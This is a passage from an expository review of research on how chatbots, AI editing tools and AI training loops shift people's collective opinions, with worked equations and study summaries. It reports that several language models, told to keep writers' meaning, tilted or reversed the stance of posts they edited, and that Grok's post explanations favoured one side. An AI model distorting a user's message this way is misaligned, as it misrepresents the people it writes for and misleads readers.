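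Rosen-Birch's last charge, that Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy completely, is mistaken. According to the passage on beSpacific, the result held after allowing for sycophancy and for partisan differences in which chatbots people use. Even when the chatbots had information about a user's political leanings, they moved hardliners on both sides away from extreme beliefs on average. The last row of the table shows why this is plausible. A chatbot that shifts its answers halfway toward each user's view still narrows the gap, though by half as much as one that doesn't. It would make hardliners more extreme only if its replies were more extreme than what they already believe.

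However, telling a chatbot a user's politics is a much milder test than the months of accumulated conversation that Matthews worries about, and an average can hide a minority of users whom the chatbot pushes towards the extremes. The simulation is therefore decent evidence that four chatbots gave moderate replies to people with a wide range of views, but very weak evidence about how much those replies would change anyone's views.

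### An earlier model with three kinds of user

Burn-Murdoch's simulated users never talked to one another. Three years earlier, in *Quantifying the Impact of Large Language Models on Collective Opinion Dynamics*, Li, Su and colleagues (2023) had added a language model to a population whose members did talk to one another. They believed their study was the first of its kind. They contrasted language models with traditional media because a newspaper or broadcaster sends messages one way, while a chatbot holds a conversation. But they also assumed that any one person's effect on the language model's output is negligible, so they gave it a constant opinion, which makes it a broadcaster in their equations.

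They simulated about a hundred people on a random network, with three kinds of user:

- Non-users listen only to other people, so β = 0.
- Partial users listen to other people and to the language model.
- People who rely on it fully adopt its opinion at the first step and keep it, so λ = 0 and β = 1.

Everyone except the last group follows a version of the bounded-confidence rule and ignores any opinion further than ε from their own. Each person's opinion counts in proportion to their "authority", the share of the population they have links to. The language model has an authority of 1, as if it had a link to everybody. For example, if a partial user is in range of the language model and of 20 people with an authority of 0.1 each, the language model gets 1/(1 + 2), or a third, of the weight the user gives to others' opinions. People also differ at random in stubbornness, which here means the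 weight they put on their own current opinion. It slows changes of opinion but doesn't tie people to their initial opinions.

Li and colleagues ran 7,986 combinations of ε, the model's opinion and the mix of users, a hundred times each. The shift in average opinion correlated only with the model's opinion, not with the proportion of users. This surprising result is probably due to their method, which varied the model's opinion evenly from one end of the scale to the other. Extra users raise the average opinion when the model is at the high end and lower it when the model is at the low end, so these effects cancel in a correlation over all the runs. When they compared individual scenarios, the mix of users made a substantial difference.

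Their results on diversity complicate the case for convergence. When everybody relied fully on the language model, disagreement vanished because everyone copied the same number. When everybody relied on it partly, final opinions were 38.6% more spread out than when nobody used it. A plausible reason, as with Dan and Eve, is that a strong source moves the people within its range and leaves the others behind. The 38.6% is an average over every position of the model, including the most extreme. In a mixed population, the spread was smallest when the model's opinion was in the middle of the scale. If people do ignore distant opinions, the hopes of Matthews and Mihm depend on chatbots staying moderate, and a chatbot with extreme views could divide its audience.

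Li and colleagues also looked for ways to counter a biased model, whose opinion they fixed at the negative end of the scale. Each round had a one-in-ten chance of adding two people who never changed their opinions. This added about 20 people to the original 100 over 100 rounds. In some runs the newcomers held the opposite opinion to the model's, and in others a neutral or random one. All three kinds significantly reduced the model's influence on average opinion, with no significant difference between them. The newcomers in effect act as small rival sources, limiting the shift in average opinion much as a second outlet does.

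The other proposals were to use education to make people more open to distant opinions, and to encourage partial rather than full reliance on language models. These proposals conflict if the aim is to preserve a variety of opinions. In the simulations, partial reliance increased variety, but greater openness (a larger ε) reduced it, most quickly once ε passed 0.5 on the paper's scale from −1 to 1.

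## The view that AI edits the messages people send each other

In the work covered in the last section, people ask a chatbot questions. People also use chatbots to write to one another. For example, someone drafts a post about rent control, asks a chatbot to improve it and publishes the result. Their friends then read an opinion that a language model has reworded, even if they never use a chatbot themselves.

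*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) presents an opinion-diffusion model in which the AI sits on the links between people rather than being a member of the network. The AI changes each opinion as it passes from the person who holds it to the people who hear it. The model covers tools that rewrite a post before publication, as LinkedIn's did until 2026, and tools that explain a post to its readers, as Grok does on X.

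### From an editor to an invisible neighbour

If person j holds the opinion xⱼ, other people hear f(xⱼ). In the simplest version,

f(x) = m x + (1 − m)ν

Here ν (the Greek letter nu) is the opinion the AI treats as neutral and leaves unchanged, and m is the share of the original opinion that remains after the edit. Earlier, m stood for the average opinion, which is written x̄ in this section. With ν = 0.7 and m = 0.9, the AI moves every post a tenth of the way towards 0.7, so a post at 0.40 becomes 0.43 and a post at 0.90 becomes 0.88.

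Putting f(xⱼ) in place of xⱼ in the Friedkin-Johnsen rule gives

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ [ m xⱼ(t) + (1 − m)ν ]

Each person's weights sum to 1, so the ν terms add up to (1 − m)ν for everybody, however many friends they have:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) [ m Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − m)ν ]

This is the constant-source equation with β = 1 − m and s = ν. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe the AI as an "invisible neighbor" that influences everyone and whose opinion never changes. They contrast their approach with that of Li and colleagues, who made the language model a separate node with a fixed opinion. Under the averaging rule, though, the two approaches are equivalent. A researcher with only a record of people's opinions could not tell whether a broadcaster had a tenth of everyone's attention or an editor had moved every post a tenth of the way toward the AI's opinion.

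The match is exact only if the AI edits everything people hear. If some people don't use it, a listener's β is (1 − m) times the share of their attention that goes to adopters, so it varies across the network. The AI also can't edit people's own thoughts, so someone who gives their own current view a weight of wᵢᵢ has a β of (1 − m)(1 − wᵢᵢ), slightly less than 1 − m.

The match also fails if people ignore distant opinions. Eve, at 0.55, ignored a source at 0.9 because she listened only to opinions within 0.2 of her own. An editor with ν = 0.9 and m = 0.9 would change Dan's 0.72 to 0.738, which is still within that range. People who would ignore a broadcaster may therefore still be moved toward its position by small edits to their friends' posts.

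### When the long-run shift exceeds the edit

Suppose again that everyone is equally stubborn and that ties are mutual and equal. Without the editor, the average opinion stays at x̄(0). With it, the average settles at x̄\*, where a constant source with β = 1 − m and s = ν would have taken it. The long-run shift is therefore

x̄\* − x̄(0) = (1 − λ)(1 − m)(ν − x̄(0)) / [ λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m) ]

Tsirtsis and colleagues compare this with the AI's "one-off bias", (1 − m)(ν − x̄(0)), which is the average change the AI makes to people's starting opinions before anyone has influenced anyone else. Dividing the long-run shift by the one-off bias leaves

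(1 − λ) / [ λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m) ]

This ratio is above 1 when m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, so the network adds to the bias if people give more weight to what survives of one another's opinions than to their own starting opinions. The ratio equals the amplification defined earlier multiplied by 1 − λ, because amplification is measured relative to the first change in what people believe, and stubborn people take on only part of the bias they read.

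The earlier rent-control numbers show the difference. The average starts at 0.40, λ is 0.3, and the editor has ν = 0.70 and m = 0.9. The one-off bias in the posts is 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03. The long-run shift is 0.057, the same as for the broadcaster. This shift is 1.9 times the one-off bias, whereas the amplification is 2.7.

The condition holds here, since 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 is greater than 0.3. With λ = 0.5 the condition fails, and the long-run shift of 0.027 is smaller than the bias in the posts. No value of m can satisfy the condition once λ reaches 0.5.

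The effect can be small even when the ratio is high. An editor with m = 0.99 has a ratio of 2.3, but its one-off bias is 0.003, so it shifts the average by only 0.007.

### How nine language models changed people's posts

To find out what real edits do, Tsirtsis and colleagues asked nine language models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families to improve tweets and to turn one-sentence arguments into posts. The texts covered 13 contested topics. The researchers told the language models to keep the writer's voice and meaning.

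Five classifiers scored each text. Each one converts the text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compares that list with the averages for human-written texts labelled "in favor" and "against". It then outputs its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the text is in favour. The researchers used a weighted average of the five scores as the text's opinion score, and defined bias as the edited text's opinion score minus the original's. The combined classifiers correctly classified 87% of the tweets and 90% of the arguments, but only 82% of the tweets about feminism.

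Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, made tweets more favourable to abortion, feminism, acknowledging climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and less favourable to atheism. Most of the other language models showed similar patterns, although some had no significant bias on a few topics.

These averages leave out edits that moved a post to the other side of the issue, because few writers would publish them. Such reversals were common, and on most topics they went mainly in one direction. The table shows how often Gemma and GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model of the nine, made them. The gun control and death penalty figures come from the argument task, and the rest come from tweets.

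| Topic | Gemma: against to for | Gemma: for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Abortion | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
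| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |

Some reversals are unmistakable. Llama 3.1 8B turned a tweet with a hashtag calling abortion murder into one tagged as pro-choice.

A bias in favour of both Clinton and Trump does not look like a simple left-wing lean. Perhaps editing makes posts more upbeat, and an upbeat post about a person or cause reads as support. That would fit the result on atheism too, because many of the posts "against" atheism are religious, and their edited versions are full of prayer and gratitude. But politics also matters, because when the researchers told Gemma that it supported conservative views, its bias in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed.

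The scores are an imperfect measure of opinion because a classifier's confidence is not the same as the strength of an opinion. One writer joked in a tweet that people kept asking about a future as a vicar. Gemma 3 27B reworded the tweet and added a request for prayers, and the tweet's score on atheism fell from 0.231 to 0.061, although the writer's view of atheism seems no different. If editing only made posts clearer, scores on both sides would move further from neutral, and the changes would largely cancel out in a sample balanced between the two sides. The direction of the bias is therefore more reliable than its size.

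Tsirtsis and colleagues also had the language models state an opinion on each topic directly. The correlation between these stated opinions and the editing biases was 0.41, so one accounts for about 17% of the variation in the other. The language models spoke well of atheism, for example, but shifted posts against it when editing them. The same chatbot can therefore have one position, s, when people ask it a question and a different one, ν, when they ask it to improve a post. Studies of chatbots' answers, like Burn-Murdoch's, can't measure ν.

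### The simulation on Twitter's network

Real ties are rarely mutual and equal, so Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated the process on a network of 81,306 Twitter users with about 1.8 million follower links. They replaced the linear f with a curve fitted to Gemma's edits. In their main abortion scenario, 40% of users leaned in favour, which put the starting average at about 0.45. The average λ was 0.3. Without AI, the average opinion stayed on the "against" side, but it rose as more users ran their posts through Gemma.

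They then fixed the share of adopters at 60% and varied the users' stubbornness and starting opinions. The long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift itself was largest when users were almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side. Networks from Facebook and Google Plus gave similar results.

The figure of 8.9 is a maximum, and it probably comes from a population with very little stubbornness. In the linear formula, the ratio cannot exceed (1 − λ)/λ, which is 2.3 at λ = 0.3 and reaches 8.9 only when λ is about 0.1. This limit is only a guide, because the simulated edits aren't linear. In one variant, people became less likely to use the AI as their opinions moved away from the middle, and less stubborn as their friends' posts diverged from their starting opinions. Strengthening the first tendency increased the shift towards the AI's side, and strengthening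 the second reduced it. Both effects are the reverse of what one would expect from the linear formula.

GPT-5.6 Luna reversed far fewer posts than Gemma on most topics, so a simulation based on Luna's edits instead of Gemma's might well show smaller shifts.

The 60% is an assumption, and a high one. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*, reports that the detection company Pangram flagged 40% of long LinkedIn posts and 30% of short ones as fully AI-generated. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 60%, since they count posts rather than people and leave out posts that AI only polished. The simulation also picks adopters at random and has them put every opinion they express through the same AI, whereas real users presumably edit only some of their posts with AI and use a variety of tools.

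### Grok's explanations on X

AI can also edit messages on the reader's side. X's "Explain this post" feature uses Grok to add context to other people's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues rebuilt the feature from X's published instructions and applied it to 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Grok gave three one-sentence claims per post in each of five runs, for a total of 1,170 claims. Another language model, GPT-5.4, then labelled each claim as for abortion, against it or neutral.

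For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most claims supported the position and 4% opposed it. The researchers defined support bias as the probability that a claim supports a pro-life post minus the probability that a claim supports a pro-choice post, and estimated it at 0.24, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.38. The corresponding bias in opposing claims was much smaller, at 0.04.

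They removed X's four guidelines one at a time to find the source of the imbalance. One guideline, to provide "truthful and based insights" that challenge mainstream narratives if necessary, added 0.20 to the support bias. Without it, neither bias was statistically significant. The platform's instructions, as well as the language model's training, can therefore set ν, and a company can change those instructions overnight.

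The audit is small and covers only posts from 2016 on one topic. Its results also fit the linear equation poorly. An editor with a pro-life ν would pull pro-choice posts towards the pro-life side, but Grok's claims supported those posts more often than they opposed them. Grok seems to have reinforced both sides, one more than the other. That could move the average opinion and also push the two camps apart, whereas a constant source under the averaging rule would not push them apart.

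Tsirtsis and colleagues think European Union law is unlikely to prevent such biases. In their reading, biased edits probably don't count as a systemic risk under the AI Act, and it is unclear whether courts would treat them as one under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. The University of Oxford (2026) likewise described such choices by platforms as far beyond current oversight.

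### Do edited posts change what people believe?

These experiments had no human writers or readers, so they can't show whether people accept biased edits or whether the edits sway readers. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied both in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main experiment, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced a version of each paragraph from the writer's own text, bullet points or just a rating of agreement. The writers could edit this version until it matched their view, but they changed it only 23% of the time, and they preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time. Warning a new group of writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme had no reliable effect on either behaviour.

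In a later experiment, nearly 8,000 readers rated their agreement with a proposal before and after reading a paragraph about it. On a 100-point scale, AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.4 points further towards the paragraph's position than human-written ones did. The advantage was 2.9 points where AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, and not significant where it had changed this little. This is direct evidence that edited text can change readers' opinions, but only from a single exposure to a stranger's paragraph. It does not show whether the effect builds up as friends read one another's posts, and the 8.9 figure depends on that build-up.

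The experiments also cast doubt on the shape of f. Readers thought writers' opinions were 4.5 points more extreme on average when AI had helped. An edit that pushes opinions away from the middle would need m above 1, which makes β = 1 − m negative, and no broadcaster corresponds to that. If AI strengthens both sides equally, the average opinion need not move. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Jaques, 2026) found something closer to a pull towards the middle, with extensive use of AI leading to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on the question. The results may differ because Röttger's writers had already taken a position and passed it to the AI, while someone who relies on a chatbot throughout an essay may never settle on one.

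Other studies suggest that AI editing can leave opinions largely unchanged. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, examined more than 880,000 texts and found that AI polishing made writing styles more alike but kept the core content. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) cites an experiment by Argyle and colleagues in which AI rephrased messages in political discussions to make them more polite and validating. People rated the conversations more highly, but their policy positions did not shift systematically. However, an edit can keep the core content and still change the emphasis slightly, and under the averaging rule a small bias matters if it recurs in every message.

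In August 2026, LinkedIn removed its AI rewriting option, the most prominent example of AI editing on a platform, after more than two years. Its replacement marks suggested changes in the draft and lets the user decide whether to apply them (Hutchinson 2026, *LinkedIn ditches post enhancement, launches Post Proofreader*). This should bring m closer to 1, but perhaps not all the way. Jaques found that language models significantly altered a text's meaning even when asked only to correct its grammar, and Röttger and colleagues found that an explicit instruction to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce the added extremity. Choosing the least distorting of several drafts cut the added extremity by more than half, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI's version then fell from 59% to 49%. A company that wants people to use its editor therefore has a commercial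 reason to leave in some of the distortion.

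## The view that a chatbot is an aggregator that learns from its own audience

Posts that people write with a chatbot's help may become training data for its next version. If they do, the chatbot fails the third condition for a broadcaster, which is independence from its audience. It is closer to an aggregator, a source whose output is a weighted average of its audience's beliefs, updated over time.

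*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with markets. A price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number, which then affects what they do. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter draws on the letters of thousands of earlier applicants. Such summaries lose information, and Farrell and colleagues expect language models to be least accurate about what is rare in their training data.

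### A model of a source that listens

The fullest mathematical version of this view comes from Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*. They add an AI to the DeGroot rule and let its position change:

s(t+1) = ρ s(t) + (1 − ρ) Σᵢ αᵢ xᵢ(t)

xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − βᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + βᵢ s(t)

The training weight αᵢ is person i's share of the AI's training data, and the weights sum to 1. (The α in the model of two rival outlets was a different quantity.) Some people count for more because they write more online, or because the company deliberately gives their text extra weight. At each step, the AI keeps a share ρ of its old position, so a high ρ means slow updating. People talk among themselves once before they hear the AI's first output, which is the weighted average of their starting beliefs.

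Nobody in this model is stubborn, so if the source were constant, everyone would end up at s. Here s changes too, and the AI and its users reach a consensus formed entirely from the users' starting beliefs. The AI affects only how much each person's starting belief counts.

In the model, each person starts with one independent and equally reliable estimate of some fact, so the best available answer is the plain average of the starting beliefs. The learning gap is the distance between the consensus and that average. Because the model assumes there is a fact to estimate, it suits the question of what rent control does to rents, but not whether rent control is fair.

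Acemoglu and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives the consensus in closed form:

consensus = (α + zW) x(0) / (1 + Σz), where z = (1 − ρ) α [ I − (I − B) W ]⁻¹

Here α is the row of training weights, x(0) is the column of starting beliefs, B is the diagonal matrix of each person's β, and I is the identity matrix. To interpret the inverse, suppose we trace an opinion back through the people it came from. At each person, there is a chance β that it came from the AI and a chance 1 − β that it came from somebody else. The inverse gives the average number of times the trail visits each person before it reaches the AI.

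### A worked example with two groups

Suppose a majority is twice the size of a minority, and people are five times as likely to have a link to a member of their own group as to a member of the other (a homophily ratio of h = 5). A majority member then divides their attention 2 × 5 to 1, giving 10/11 to the majority and 1/11 to the minority. A minority member divides theirs 2 to 5, giving 2/7 to the majority and 5/7 to the minority. The majority's opinion starts at 1 and the minority's at 0, so the right answer, the average across the whole population, is 0.667.

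Without AI, a person's influence is proportional to the number of people they hear, as in the example of Ann, Ben and Cal. The two groups' influence is in the ratio 2 × 11 to 1 × 7, so the consensus is 22/29 = 0.759. The majority has too much influence because its members hear mostly one another.

Now add an AI with β = 0.2 for everyone and ρ = 0.5. The theorem takes three steps:

1. The inverse has the rows (4.275, 0.725) and (2.280, 2.720). Each row sums to 5, since a trail with a one-in-five chance of reaching the AI lasts five steps on average.
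2. If 90% of the training weight is on the majority, z = 0.5 × [0.9 × (4.275, 0.725) + 0.1 × (2.280, 2.720)] = (2.038, 0.462).
3. After one round of talk the majority is at 0.909 and the minority at 0.286. The consensus is (0.9 + 2.038 × 0.909 + 0.462 × 0.286) / (1 + 2.5) = 2.884/3.5 = 0.824.

With half the training weight on each group, z is (1.639, 0.861) and the consensus is 2.236/3.5 = 0.639. The first AI increases the learning gap from 0.092 to 0.157, and the second reduces it to 0.028.

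When both groups rely on the AI equally, the consensus is a weighted average of the majority's training weight and the consensus without AI. In this example it is 0.463α + 0.537 × 0.759, where α now stands for the majority's share of the training weight. Training data that mirrored the population, with α = 0.667, would give a consensus of 0.716. This is closer to 0.667 than the consensus without AI, but still too high because the network's own bias remains. To reach 0.667, the AI would have to give the majority only 56% of the weight. Any α between 36% and 76% improves on having no AI, and Acemoglu and colleagues prove that such a range exists whenever the company knows the network and how much each group relies on the AI.

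### Why slow updating is safer

A company is unlikely to know those things exactly. In the table, the training data stays representative of the population, but the group of people who use the AI changes. Without AI, the consensus is 0.759.

| Who relies on the AI (β = 0.2) | Consensus, ρ = 0.5 | Consensus, ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 0.716 | 0.680 |
| Majority only | 0.697 | 0.677 |
| Minority only | 0.775 | 0.732 |

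When only the minority uses the faster AI, learning gets worse even though its data is representative. Two thirds of the AI's input comes from the majority, so it passes majority opinions to the minority but passes nothing to the majority.

The slower AI improves learning in all three cases. Its first output is a fair average of what people believed before they influenced one another, and it stays close to that average while they talk. As ρ approaches 1, the AI becomes a broadcaster fixed at that average. A fast AI keeps retraining on beliefs that the network has already distorted and that its own answers have affected.

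Acemoglu and colleagues call a training weight robust if it beats having no AI for every combination of β in the two groups and every level of homophily within a range. Their Theorem 2 shows that a range of robust weights exists if ρ is above a threshold but not if it is below, and they prove that this threshold is at least 1/2. For a majority twice the size of the minority and h between 5 and 41, the threshold is about 0.98 by their formulas, so the AI may replace only about 2% of its position in each round of conversation.

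This test is demanding because a weight fails if it does harm in a single extreme case, such as one group relying on the AI completely while the other ignores it. The theorem therefore implies that no company could choose a mix of data that guarantees a fast AI won't make learning worse. It does not imply that a fast AI usually makes learning worse.

### Segregation and the choice of training data

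Homophily makes a bias towards the majority worse. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that if the majority is r times the size of the minority and has more than r²/(r² + 1) of the training weight, the AI always increases the learning gap. The gap also grows with homophily. In the example, the majority is twice the size of the minority, so the cut-off is 80%.

Giving the minority extra weight has a less regular effect. If people rely on the AI only lightly, the extra weight helps at moderate levels of homophily and does harm at low and high levels. The table shows the learning gap for β = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5.

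| | h = 2 | h = 5 | h = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.048 | 0.092 | 0.122 |
| 90% of training weight on the majority | 0.111 | 0.157 | 0.202 |
| 40% of training weight on the majority | 0.060 | 0.074 | 0.157 |

At h = 2 the network is only slightly biased, and the minority-weighted AI overcorrects. At h = 5 the network's bias and the AI's partly cancel. At h = 20 the groups hardly hear each other, so the AI becomes the main link between them and its training weights largely determine the consensus. The weights account for 34% of the consensus at h = 2, 46% at h = 5 and 72% at h = 20. A company that raised the weight of an underrepresented group would therefore need to know how segregated its users were to tell whether it had helped.

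### One global aggregator or several local ones

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global AI with several specialised ones. They suppose there are two topics and each group has first-hand knowledge of only one, as tenants might know about rents and nurses about hospitals. A local aggregator trains only on the group that knows its topic, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. It could be a specialised AI, a local newspaper or a professional body.

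In the model, local aggregators always improve learning on both topics compared with having no aggregator. Replacing them with one global aggregator makes learning worse on at least one topic. The next table gives the errors in the running example, where the informed group starts at the right answer, 1, and the other group starts at 0. For the local aggregators, the informed group has β = 0.2 and the other group has β = 0.1.

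| | Error on the majority's topic | Error on the minority's topic |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.241 | 0.759 |
| Global AI, 90% weight on the majority | 0.176 | 0.824 |
| Global AI, 50% weight on the majority | 0.361 | 0.639 |
| Local aggregators | 0.144 | 0.491 |

The errors in each of the first three rows sum to 1. Under a global AI, each group has the same share of influence on both topics, so whatever one group gains on its own topic, the other loses on its own. Local aggregators can raise both the tenants' influence on rents and the nurses' influence on hospitals, and their errors sum to 0.635.

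The result depends heavily on what "global" means. Acemoglu and colleagues' global AI has to use the same training weights for every topic, while the local aggregators start with the informed group already identified. A real language model presumably draws more on medical writing when someone asks about medicine, and to that extent it works like a set of local aggregators. The uninformed group also starts with a definite belief of 0, though many real people in that position would say they did not know. The theorem is a good argument against weighting everybody's opinion equally on every subject, but a weaker one against using a single chatbot.

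### When recycled opinions look like new evidence

Each user in Acemoglu and colleagues' model gets one piece of evidence, at the start. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a steady supply of new evidence may not correct errors, because people can mistake their own opinions for independent confirmation.

Suppose a tenant has weak evidence that rent control works and tells a chatbot that it works. The chatbot's makers train it on such conversations, and it later tells the tenant that rent control works. If the tenant treats this as a second source, they count the same evidence twice. The tenant sounds more certain in the next conversation, and the chatbot learns from that too.

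In the model, *n* people each receive new evidence at every step and exchange beliefs, each held with some degree of certainty, with one AI. The AI multiplies each person's certainty by *a* before adding it to its own, and each person does the same with the AI's certainty, using *b*. Certainty that passes through the AI and back is therefore multiplied by *n* × *a* × *b* on every round trip. If this factor is above 1, certainty grows exponentially, while new evidence adds only a fixed amount per step. People then become so certain of early errors that later evidence cannot correct them, and the group locks in to a false belief. If the factor is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth.

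With 100 users, a and b need to be only slightly above 0.1 for lock-in. But Qiu and colleagues point out that the threshold does not automatically become easier to cross as n grows, because people place less trust in each member of a large group. For example, a poll of five million strangers may sway a reader less than a talk with five friends.

They also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, acting as people. Another copy read all their opinions on a topic and announced a summary, which the simulated people took to be an expert's view. On all four topics, taken from a Reddit debating forum, opinions became concentrated near 0.1 or 0.9. On one topic, the average rose from about 0.5 to around 0.9. Averaging with equal weights would have kept it near 0.5, so the summaries evidently did more than average. The language model's own bias on the topic may explain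 the rise, as it did in the simulated discussions of Probine and colleagues, and if so, the result is partly evidence that the chatbot acts as a broadcaster.

### Evidence from chat logs

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in real use by analysing WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI models on a free website over about a year. They extracted about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts as leaves and broad ones near the top. Their measure of diversity is high when the branches of two concepts picked at random from users' messages meet only near the top of the tree. The main analysis kept the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

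If chatbots absorb their users' views and feed them back, diversity should start to fall faster whenever a version trained on newer human data replaces an old one. The logs covered three usable version switches, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three. The overall trends were mixed, with the diversity of value-laden concepts falling over the year among GPT-4 users and rising among GPT-3.5 users.

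Qiu and colleagues then followed the most active 1% of users across the switches to check whether the change was due to different people arriving. The estimated effect on diversity was negative in all six versions of this analysis, but statistically significant in only two. They call their evidence early-stage and write that they "aren't yet certain why there are such drops".

The evidence is weakest on whether the switch changed users' beliefs. A new version may differ in ability, style or willingness to discuss politics, and any of these could change what people type. The measure also records which concepts come up, not what users think of them. A hundred users arguing both sides of abortion would score as less diverse than a hundred agreeing about a hundred different issues. The study shows that users' messages changed when the chatbot did, which is necessary for the feedback loop but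 far from sufficient.

### Knowledge collapse

An aggregator that leaves the average belief correct can still do damage if rare knowledge disappears. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, modelled this with 25 people who add to a shared stock of public knowledge. In his model, true knowledge is a bell-shaped distribution with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. People can pay full price for a sample from the whole distribution, or less for an AI's sample, which always lies within 0.75 standard deviations of the mean. They choose based on how much each type of sample has recently improved public knowledge.

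Peterson measured the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when the AI was no cheaper, 0.22 when it was 20% cheaper and 0.40 when it was half price. It grows over time because each new generation takes existing public knowledge as the full range of what there is to know, which narrows the AI's cut-off. Without this step, the tails thin out only once. The loss is also small if the AI's samples extend to two standard deviations, or if people quickly notice how valuable rare knowledge has become.

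The cut-off at 0.75 is an assumption, but language models do seem to favour the familiar. Peterson had each of two small models, Phi-2 and Llama2-13b, list twenty languages 100 times. Italian came up 508 times and sign languages once, although Italian has about 68 million speakers and sign languages have about 72 million users.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a 2026 economics paper, describes another way knowledge could collapse, even if the AI is neither narrow nor biased. In the paper, people who work something out for themselves also add a little to what their community knows. An AI that gives them good advice about their own situations removes the reason to make that effort, so shared knowledge shrinks. MIT's summary describes a "sweet spot" at which a modestly accurate AI makes people better off, while a very accurate one makes them worse off. It also describes a tipping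 point, below which knowledge and the incentive to learn decline together.

This prediction depends on how much less people learn as AI improves. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that this was not measured for the model. It also calls the assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge "increasingly difficult to sustain". If AI adds to the common stock of knowledge, people can contribute less without the stock shrinking.

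*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) reports a less alarming result. It simulates 1,000 people in a world where the best behaviour has a 1% chance of changing at each step. People can look for the best behaviour themselves, which carries a penalty and often fails, or copy another person or an AI without one. The AI resets to the population's average at every step, the equivalent of ρ = 0. In the long run, about 58% of people had the right behaviour, the same as when there was nobody to copy. Because copying carries no penalty, people stop investigating until copying works no better than doing their own research.

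According to *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026), Collins and colleagues found that this changes when people go back and learn for themselves after a failed copy. In both this model and Peterson's, the outcome depends on whether people find out that the AI's answer was wrong. They are much more likely to find out if they asked for a recipe than if they asked about the effects of rent control.

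### How far deployed chatbots learn from their users

All these models assume that users' beliefs feed back into the chatbot. This could happen when the company trains a new version on users' conversations, when users publish text that later becomes training data, or when the chatbot searches the web. Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate α or ρ for any real system. Qiu and colleagues did not know whether OpenAI had trained on the conversations they studied, and assumed only that those conversations resembled ChatGPT use in general.

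Some of the human input to training doesn't come from the audience. Farrell and colleagues note that tens of thousands of employees rate language models' outputs during training. The company chooses these raters and writes their instructions, and their opinions may differ from users' opinions.

Retraining is also slow. The GPT-3.5 versions in WildChat date from March, June and the following January, and a version without web search does not change between releases. Suppose a new version appeared every six months and fully adopted its audience's current views, which is surely an overestimate. Then ρ would be about 0.96 per round if people compared opinions with their friends weekly, and about 0.995 if they did so daily. These values fall on either side of the 0.98 threshold in the earlier example, so even with a known retraining schedule, applying the theorem requires measuring how fast opinions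 spread between people.

AI-written text may also enter the training data, so a language model learns from earlier models as well as from people. In an early experiment that Peterson reproduces, researchers repeatedly trained a small language model on its own output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) presents variety among language models as a protection, which fits Acemoglu and colleagues' case against a single aggregator. But Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed the research on this "model collapse" and found eight definitions of it. They concluded that several of the best-known scenarios rest on unrealistic conditions and are easy to avoid.

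Web search is a much faster route, because a chatbot can read a page published this morning without any retraining. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports that language models' answers collapse when the documents they retrieve are ones they wrote themselves. Filtering out AI-written pages would not fully solve this. In the paper's example, a journalist asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes the article unaided. No AI detector would flag the article, because a human wrote it, even though the chatbot chose the films. Search also gives weight to people who publish pages that search engines rank highly. Most users publish no such pages, so a chatbot that searches the web is still not a fair summary of its users.

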